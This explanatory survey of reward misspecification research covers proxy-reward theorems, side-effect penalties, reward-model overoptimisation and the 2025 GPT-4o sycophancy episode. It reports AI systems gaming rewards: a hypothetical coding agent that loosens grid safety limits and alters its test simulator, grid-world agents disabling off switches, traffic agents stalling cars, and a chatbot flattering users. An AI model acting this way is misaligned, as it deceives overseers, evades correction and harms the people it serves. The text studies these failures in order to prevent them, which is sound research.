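Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of this process. A state of the world s consists of L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and the person values all of them. The true reward, which they call utility and write as U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if

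C(s) ≤ 0,

where C also rises with every attribute. Once the resources are fully in use, one attribute can go up only if another goes down. Each attribute i also has a floor, bᵢ, below which it cannot fall. The robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

Their first theorem states that if this process settles at a state s*, then

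s*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy omits.

To see why, suppose that an omitted attribute is still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state would be possible and would have a higher proxy score, so the robot has not finished optimising.

An attribute at its floor is not necessarily a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable and the gains elsewhere may be worth more. The second theorem identifies when the person must end up worse off. It concerns the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as some level u:

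{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}.

Suppose that for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility at least u is bounded, so that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or has utility below u. Then for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, full optimisation pushes the person's utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the set is unbounded for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that a robot can optimise fully without this happening.

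Suppose two attributes satisfy s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10 and the proxy is s₁ alone. If the person's utility is s₁ + s₂, the robot can push s₂ down to −1,000 and s₁ up to 1,010, and the utility is still 10, because each unit taken from s₂ adds one to s₁. Now suppose the utility is −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), so that each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before. At (5, 5) the utility is about −0.01. If s₂ can fall no lower than −5, the robot ends at (15, −5), where the utility is about −148. If s₂ can fall to −10, the robot ends at (20, −10), where the utility is about −22,026.

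Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content on a website. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of only revenue and engagement, because they are easier to measure than well-being.

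Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the site starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and the other two attributes at 6.78. The table shows a system that raises revenue and engagement equally and lowers the other two equally, using all the resources throughout.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
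| 5 | 5 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the site had too little revenue and engagement. Once the proxy passes 10, its value in the third column, every further gain lowers the designer's utility, and the last 0.14 points lower it by almost 1.9. This happens because of the squares. At the start, giving up 0.1 points of well-being allows about 0.31 more points of revenue. When well-being is at 1 and revenue at 7, it allows about 0.014.

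Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the word sensitivity for the utility that an attribute provides per unit of resource:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

The second theorem applies if U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, the sensitivity of every attribute falls towards zero as the attribute grows, and the amount of resources needed for an extra unit always stays above some fixed positive amount. Diminishing returns of this kind are common, so the condition is not unusual.

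### What the result depends on

The recommendation example does not quite fit the model, because C has to rise with every attribute and the square of a negative number falls as the number rises towards zero. Pushing well-being down to −3 would use as many resources as raising it to 3, so the system would gain nothing by pushing it below zero, wherever the floor was set. The paper presents the example as a case of the second theorem, but the loss stops at 14.1 instead of growing without limit.

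The designer is also more likely to end up worse off when the system takes over something that already works well. A site that began with all four attributes at 2 would have a utility of 8, and full optimisation of the same proxy would raise it to 14.1. The designer would gain overall, although stopping earlier would be better still. From the better starting point in the table, full optimisation would lower utility from 17.6 to 17.3 even if the proxy omitted only one of the four attributes.

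The theorems also cover only attributes that the proxy omits entirely, not those it gives too little weight. If the proxy gave diversity and well-being half their proper weight, the system would settle with each of them at 3.2 and each of the other two attributes at 6.3, for a utility of 19.0. With a tenth of their proper weight, the utility would be 15.5. A reward inferred from a person's choices may well give at least a small weight to everything the person cares about. The theorems don't cover such a reward, though a very small weight gives an attribute little protection.

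Finally, the model makes every attribute compete with every other. In reality, an attribute that the reward ignores can help the robot earn reward. A frightened patient may refuse to open their mouth, so a feeding robot has a reason to keep the patient calm even if its reward ignores calmness. It loses that reason if it has an easier way to get the food in.

One remedy in the model is a robot that keeps all the omitted attributes unchanged. If the proxy is correct about the remaining attributes, any gain in it is then a gain in utility. In the recommendation example, however, this robot would achieve nothing. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6.78, the squares of revenue and engagement can add up to at most 8, and the starting values of 2 and 2 are already the best split. Utility would stay at 17.6, although 20 is possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that avoiding effects on a large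 and unknown set of attributes is hard in practice. They also analyse a remedy in which a person keeps updating the proxy, which is one way for the robot to accept correction.

### How much a safe reward would have to specify

A designer who notices that the reward leaves out an attribute can add it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that this usually fixes the particular failure, and that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless. But they argue that a sufficiently capable machine has too many ways to fail for anyone to exclude them all in advance.

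In their model, an agent knows how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the outcome. They call such objectives consequentialist, in contrast to objectives that judge the actions themselves, such as imitating people.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two levels of expected true reward. The first, V₀, is the best that a policy can achieve when it is chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the person's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second, V̄, is the best that can result when a highly capable agent optimises a reward that contains no information about the true one. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might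 rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues consider cases where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it. They choose a safety threshold V† between the two and count anything below it as catastrophic.

This definition makes catastrophe relative. The threshold can be close to V₀, the value of leaving the machine unused, so an outcome only somewhat worse than that may count as catastrophic. The definition does capture the idea that danger comes from competence. In their example, an electricity company has a coding agent maintain the software for its grid, and scores it on the number of outages and on tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce the count and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a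 huge blackout. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to do this, because it would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

Their main theorem gives the least amount of information about the true reward, in bits, that a proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, where the average is over the environments it might face. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with the probabilities shown, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises an unrelated one.

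D grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because the designer needs more bits to pick one out. The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know which outcomes the environment will allow. The proxy therefore has to rank enough safe outcomes near the top that the agent can reach at least one of them. If each is within reach with probability p, about 1/p of them are needed. If none of them is within reach, the agent takes the highest-ranked outcome it can reach, which is no more likely to be safe than one picked at random.

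For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the plan might need millions or billions of them. This estimate seems hasty, because D measures the information needed to find some safe outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to describe one in full. Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, with a true reward of 1, that the rest have a reward of 0, and that V† is 0.5. D is then about 4 bits in the paper's simplified version of the theorem. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot to collect from two-way comparisons, since each answer supplies at most one bit, but it is small next to the text that language models train on. For D to reach a terabyte, only about one outcome in 2 to the power of ten trillion could be safe. Safe outcomes might be that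 rare, since almost every random sequence of events is nonsense, but the paper does not show that they are.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that a patient dislikes spilled soup reveals nothing about spilled tea. Reward learning is useful only because this assumption is false. A second theorem relaxes it by grouping outcomes into sets, with the same reward throughout each set and independent rewards across sets. The result then depends on the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a set. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, but their argument supposes that the outcomes in a set are either all within reach or all out of reach. If a set contained a billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being reachable, the agent could reach at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, and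 the factor 1/p would drop from a billion to 1.6. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes. The factor also disappears if one set is almost always within reach, such as the set of outcomes in which the machine switches itself off and everyone carries on as before.

The theorem covers only an objective that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect that an agent would need less information at the start if it kept learning what people want. They leave open whether the theorem applies to systems that stop training early and then run unchanged, because these systems do not explicitly optimise anything while in use.

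Their last theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns a weaker optimiser, which starts from the best policies available without any knowledge and is penalised for moving away from them. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some strength of optimisation give an expected true reward above V₀, as long as the starting policies sometimes differ in how well they do. Similarly, in the earlier list of 1,000 options, picking the better of two random draws beat picking one at random. But the theorem only proves that a suitable strength exists. It does not give a way to find it, and the improvement over V₀ could be tiny.

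### Penalising lost possibilities

Since nobody can list everything a reward omits, some researchers have tried to discourage side effects in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe such methods with one formula. At each step the robot receives

r(s, a) − β · d(s_next ; s′_next),

where r is the ordinary reward, s_next is the state that follows the action, s′_next is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The baseline might be the state that would have followed if the robot had done nothing.

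Suppose, for example, that the feeding robot scores 0 for doing nothing and loses q points whenever a portion of food is gone for good, whether the patient has eaten it or it is on the floor. Under the reward that ignores spills, careful feeding now scores 3 − q and hasty feeding, which loses an extra portion, scores 3.5 − 2q. The robot feeds carefully if q is between 0.5 and 3, even though nothing in its score singles out spills. If q is smaller, it feeds hastily, and if q is larger, it doesn't feed the patient. The designer has to choose q from the right range without knowing what the reward omits.

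Relative reachability measures how many states the robot has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 ).

N is the number of states, and R(s; x) is close to 1 if the robot can get from s to x quickly and 0 if it can never get there. Suppose a room has 100 possible states and breaking a glass rules out 60 of them. If delays do not matter, the penalty is 0.6. If breaking a second glass rules out another 20, the penalty rises to 0.8. An older approach penalised a robot only for being unable to return to its starting state. That penalty reaches its maximum when the first glass breaks, so it gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking the second.

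The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a diner. When the baseline was the starting state, the robot took the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible and the penalty did not distinguish the robot's effects from the diner's. When the baseline was a world in which the robot had never acted, it left the sushi alone, but in another test it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt and then put the vase back so that it broke. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot was penalised for as long as the vase stayed intact.

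Both problems went away with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step and then projects both choices forward. With this baseline, relative reachability also passed a third test, in which a robot had to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner.

The main objection, also raised in the paper, is that the method cannot be computed exactly outside such toy worlds, because it requires the reachability of every state from every other, and a world with a million states has a trillion pairs. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so a robot driver judged against that crash would receive no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

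This kind of penalty helps when a reward leaves something out, but it protects much less against a reward for the wrong thing. The robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head because the learned reward assigned a high value to that position. Relative reachability would hardly penalise the movement, since the robot can easily bring the spoon back.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

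Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a set of other reward functions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, begin from a designer who will notice mistakes and correct the reward. A robot that has broken the factory's equipment by then cannot do well under any correction. So the robot should stay able to pursue the correct reward, and they propose to achieve this by keeping it able to pursue many arbitrary ones. The robot optimises

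R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the robot could earn under the i-th auxiliary reward after taking action a, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not apply when a robot disables its off switch. A robot that is about to be shut down can earn nothing under any reward function, so disabling the switch increases what it can earn.

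Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds. The robot could trap a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt, or block a moving pallet from reaching someone. Without a penalty, it did the first three. The penalised robot avoided all five behaviours with 30 random auxiliary rewards, and a simpler version behaved well with just five rewards. This is surprising because random rewards contain no information about what the designer wants. The penalty probably works because a trapped crate gets in the way of many goals, so almost any sample of goals includes some that it affects.

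Relative reachability failed two of these tests, but the version tested used the baseline that had already caused problems in the vase example, and it penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their design choices, so the comparison does not show that random rewards are better than reachability.

The simpler version, which compared only the next step, disabled the off switch. The robot had two steps in which to do this, so if it did nothing on the first, it could still disable the switch on the second. Disabling it immediately therefore appeared to change very little. With a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty before scaling was 1 when it should have been 250. Projecting the effects of acting and of doing nothing several steps ahead fixed this, but it requires an accurate model of the environment.

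The method also worked in much larger worlds built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports that with just one random auxiliary reward, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss of efficiency.

The main difficulty is choosing λ, the strength of the penalty. In every grid world except the one with the vase, the robot earned 1 point for reaching a goal square. Doing so also ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and incurred a penalty of λ. With λ above 1, the robot never went to the goal. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer start with a high λ and lower it until the robot does something useful. This assumes that, as λ falls, the robot becomes useful before it becomes harmful. Overman and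 Bayati (2026) object in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety. Their version, for language-model agents, strengthens the penalty after each observed harm and weakens it after safe actions.

### Leaving room for future tasks

Both penalties began as plausible measures that happened to work. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derived one from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the robot to do something else afterwards. A robot that breaks a vase today cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. They add a bonus for being able to complete an unknown future task:

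bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^nᵢ(s).

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the robot would need to complete it from state s, and D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then.

On its own, this bonus brings back the sushi problem, because the robot can do more with an uneaten plate. The method therefore compares the robot with an imaginary one that did nothing from the start and ended up in state s′. In a predictable world, the exponent becomes the larger of nᵢ(s) and nᵢ(s′). The robot then gets no credit for preserving a task that would have become impossible if it had done nothing.

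The table gives the average number of times per episode that the robot interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect. In the last two columns, the robot had to collect coins without pushing boxes into places it could not retrieve them from. "Approximate" means a small neural network estimated the bonus.

| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
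| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no comparison | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with comparison | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with comparison, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked perfectly whenever it could run, but it ran out of memory with only three boxes on a small grid. The approximate version could handle three boxes and prevented about two thirds of the side effects.

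Choosing the baseline is again the harder problem. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalises the robot for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so the baseline already includes the broken vase and the robot gains nothing by closing the door. They therefore recommend comparing the robot with one that never acted.

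That is the baseline that led the earlier robot to put the vase back on the conveyor belt. In a predictable world, the new bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability with that baseline, and the 2020 tests did not include the belt with the vase. In 2018, one version of relative reachability avoided the problem because it ignored how long the robot would take to reach a state, so moving the vase, which is reversible, was not penalised. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, likewise link the main unsolved problems of these penalties to basic design decisions.

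### When the person reveals the reward late

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) uses an assistance game to define the problem these penalties are meant to solve. In the game, the person knows the true reward but reveals it only at some later, random time. Until then the robot learns nothing about the reward and has only a probability distribution over what it might be. The paper compares the robot to a restaurant that should prepare for a range of possible orders before its first customer arrives.

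If the person has the same probability p of revealing the reward at every step, the robot's best policy before then is to maximise

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)],

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. E[R(s)] is the average reward of the state over everything the person might want. V_R(s) is the most that the robot could earn from that state onwards once it knew that the reward was R, so the second term measures how well prepared it is.

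Suppose the robot can stay in a tidy state, with an average reward of 1 and a future value of 50, or in a messy one, with an average reward of 2 and a future value of 40. If p is 0.1, the tidy state scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 and the messy one scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8, so the robot stays tidy. If p is 0.01, the scores are 1.49 and 2.38, so it chooses the messy state. Caution is the better choice only if the person is likely to speak up soon. If the person never does, the robot can do no better than maximise the average reward.

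Turner and colleagues used this game to test attainable utility preservation in the grid worlds with the crate and the person. They revealed the true reward after ten steps and compared the penalised robot with one that had optimised only the original reward. Across 1,000 random true rewards, the penalised robot did better 78 per cent of the time in the crate world but only 49 per cent in the person world, a difference they could not explain.

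The results were more lopsided when the true reward favoured reaching the goal and penalised the side effect, as a designer would probably intend. The penalised robot then scored 472 points more in the crate world and 495 more in the other. With the sign of that reward reversed, so that the person wanted the side effect, it scored only 2 and 20 points less. The robot can easily trap the crate later but can't undo it, so it loses little by waiting even if the person turns out to want it trapped.

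The game does not determine which penalty to use. Turner and colleagues did not derive any existing method as the game's solution, and the distribution over possible rewards may be as hard to write down as the reward itself. They also warn that a robot that maximises its own future options may prevent people from correcting it. This cannot happen in the game, because the person reveals the reward at the same rate whatever the robot does. But a robot outside the game could increase its options by disabling its off switch, a gain that attainable utility preservation penalises and R′ rewards.

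## What happened when wrong rewards were optimised harder

When researchers hold a wrong reward fixed and strengthen the optimiser, the true reward often rises at first and then falls. The fall can be gradual or sudden, and in some experiments it doesn't happen. The clearest measurements come from simulations, where researchers know the true reward. Nobody can write down the true reward for a chatbot that millions of people use, so the evidence for chatbots consists of ratings, complaints and samples of conversations.

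### More capable agents with hand-written rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine wrong rewards in four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave too little weight to one of the true aims. Others used a different quantity in place of the aim, such as speed instead of travel time, or measured the aim on only part of the road network.

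They then made the agents more capable, mostly by enlarging the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but also by trying longer training, finer control over actions and more accurate observations. With five of the nine wrong rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases it dropped suddenly.

One of the sudden drops in true reward happened in a task where cars join a busy highway from a side road. The true reward depended mainly on commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. Small networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers a little. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the side road. Suppose all 20 cars drive at 25 metres per second if the last one merges, but the other 19 drive at 30 if it stays stopped. Stopping that car raises the average speed from 25 to 28.5, but its commuting time keeps growing.

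Extrapolating from the true reward of the smaller networks would not have predicted this. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and each of their three detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

Whether the larger networks did harm depends on which reward is treated as the true one. In the epidemic task, the proxy left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Its true reward fell because strict rules are unpopular when few people seem to be ill. In the insulin task, the proxy measured the risk to the patient's health, while the true reward measured the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. The larger network lowered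 the risk but used more insulin. At the paper's prices ($0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit), avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the network used so much more insulin that it cost more than it saved. Many patients would still prefer this policy, even though the paper counts it as misaligned, and later researchers swapped the two rewards, making health risk the true reward and cost the proxy.

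Larger networks did no harm with the other four rewards. One of these rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they also scored more game points, the true reward. With a different Riverraid reward, which penalised jerky movement too lightly, larger networks did no harm but longer training did. A designer who tested only one way of strengthening the agent could therefore miss the problem.

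Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not have revealed most of these failures either. Across 30 runs of each policy, the two were positively correlated in most of the tasks where the true reward fell. The correlation was weaker at the end of training than near the start, but still high.

This is only indirect evidence about inferred rewards. The researchers wrote the nine rewards to represent particular kinds of mistake, so we can't use five failures out of nine to estimate how often a reward learned from people would fail. But with inferred rewards too, a more capable optimiser can find a strategy that a weaker one never tried.

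### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect for rewards learned from comparisons. Using real people would have required judgements on an enormous number of answers, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from most of those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

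They optimised in two ways: best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-rated of n answers, and reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured the strength of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised language model and the original one. For best-of-n sampling this is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that these formulas fitted the average gold score:

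best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d)

R is the gain over the original language model, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon the errors overtake the gains. The second formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

As an illustration, let best-of-n sampling have α = 1 and β = 0.25, though the real values vary with the reward model. The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gain is α²/(4β) = 1.

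| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

With these coefficients, over-optimisation is mild. Picking the best of 16 answers gives nine tenths of the possible gain, and overshooting to 1,000 answers loses only a twentieth of that possible gain. Best-of-n sampling is a weak optimiser because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model the previous step produced, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so ordinary training can reach a much larger KL.

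Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the scores up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaked and fell at a much higher KL than with best-of-n sampling. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. KL is therefore a poor way to compare different optimisers, but it works well for studying one at a time.

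Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more optimisation was possible before the gold model's score fell. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance.

The language model's size mattered less than the traffic experiments would suggest. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. One possible reason is that the small traffic networks could not carry out the harmful strategy, whereas even the smaller language model could already write the answers that the proxy overrated. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for systems capable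 enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to distribution shift, because the optimiser's curse alone would leave the gold score lower than the proxy predicted but would not make it fall. For example, a proxy may keep rewarding length after longer answers have stopped being better.

If that is right, collecting fresh comparisons during training should help. Suppose a designer splits the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If every round follows the same formula, each contributes (d/k)(α − β·ln(d/k)), and together they give

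R = d(α − β·ln d + β·ln k).

The extra term, β·d·ln k, is the benefit of the new data. It cannot grow forever, since the formula would then predict unlimited reward for enough rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold model, a large reward model, stands in for human judgement. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the small reward model rated "A sponge" highest, which is correct. Out of 100, it preferred an answer describing a tornado, which the gold model gave a low score. But out of 30,000, it preferred one describing a pothole, and the gold model wrongly scored that above the sponge. The curves show how far optimisation separates the small model's scores from those of a larger model of the same design. They leave out any further gap between the gold model's scores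 and what people want.

Over-optimisation can happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern for direct preference optimisation and two similar methods, in models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reused the gold-model design to test whether combining several reward models delays the fall in the gold model's score.

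### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws beats the average by at most σ·√(2·ln N). A dataset of M comparisons mentions at most 2M answers. If a share p of them would suit the question at hand, then about 2pM candidates are available about which the data reveal anything, and any other answer is no better than average as far as the assistant can tell. Whatever the method of optimisation, this gives

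gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the largest KL divergence that the designer allows.

The limit rises very slowly with data. If every answer suited every question (p = 1) and K were large, 600 comparisons would allow a gain of at most 3.8σ. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, the limit would be 5.2σ, which is 37 per cent higher. Each extra unit of K is worth having only if the designer collects about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

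Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on the labels and, for each amount of data M, found the value of n at which best-of-n sampling did best. The peak gain grew in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line in M and 99.0 per cent for a plain logarithm, so the results for that proxy do not clearly favour the square root over the logarithm. The evidence for the square root is better with the two larger proxies. The pattern also held, slightly less closely, when a third of the labels were randomly reversed.

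The theory describes the best gain that the data allow, but covers little of what happens past the peak. With the proxy that Aouad and colleagues use to prove their result, the gain levels off and never falls. This proxy rates each answer at the average true reward given the data, so an answer that has never been compared with anything gets an average rating, and extra optimisation does not favour it. This suggests that the falling curves come from reward models that give unfamiliar answers high ratings instead of average ones. As with Smith and Winkler's adjustment, a designer rarely knows enough to compute this ideal proxy. The experiments also involved no human judgements and no further training of the language model.

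### Correcting one bias at a time

Developers usually respond to a fault in a reward model by correcting that fault. If the optimised chatbot writes answers that are too long, for example, they may subtract a penalty for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested whether optimisation then exploits another fault. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on the scores of a published reward model, and subtracted up to 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. They ran the training four times at each penalty strength.

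| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answer (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that accuracy and the answer length would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which shows that the penalty was responsible.

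It is less clear that optimisation moved from one bias to another. Reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident, and Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimisation shifted towards this bias once the length penalty stopped longer answers from scoring higher. But the penalty would also encourage leaving out phrases like "I'm not certain, but" even if the reward model did not favour confidence, because this is an easy way to shorten an answer. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either would be a problem for the developer, but a better reward model would help only with the first.

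Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can tell whether such a correction will help. Suppose that answers vary in length, confidence and quality, each with a standard deviation of 1. The person cares only about quality, but the learned reward is the sum of all three. Optimising this reward with a KL penalty of strength 1 raises average quality by 1, plus the correlation of quality with length, plus the correlation of quality with confidence. If longer answers from the original language model tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5, and confidence is unrelated to quality, the gain is 1.5, and removing length from the reward reduces it to 1. If longer answers tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5, removing length raises the gain from 0.5 to 1.

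The correction helps one language model and harms another. A benchmark that scores the reward model on a fixed set of answers gives the same result in both cases, because the reward model, the correction and the answers are the same. To find out whether the correction helps, the developer has to optimise against the corrected reward and examine the result.

The proof does not show that biases usually replace one another. Under the paper's definition, a correction counts as substitution if any other irrelevant feature changes and the true reward does not improve. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, the other irrelevant feature becomes less common, which few people would describe as one bias replacing another.

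The practical complaint is easier to accept, because none of 30 published attempts to correct such biases reported enough to show that it had removed one bias without changing another. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though in some cases this appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues reran the tests. Another twelve reported an improvement after optimisation but did not check a stated list of other biases. One correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a whole set of prompts. But an optimiser chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those, four recent reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. Three of the four were more biased about length than before.

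### Flattery in ChatGPT

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, an April 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, puts excessive length in the same class of reward hacking as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them.

*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a case of sycophancy in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

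The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The usual pre-release tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to release the update.

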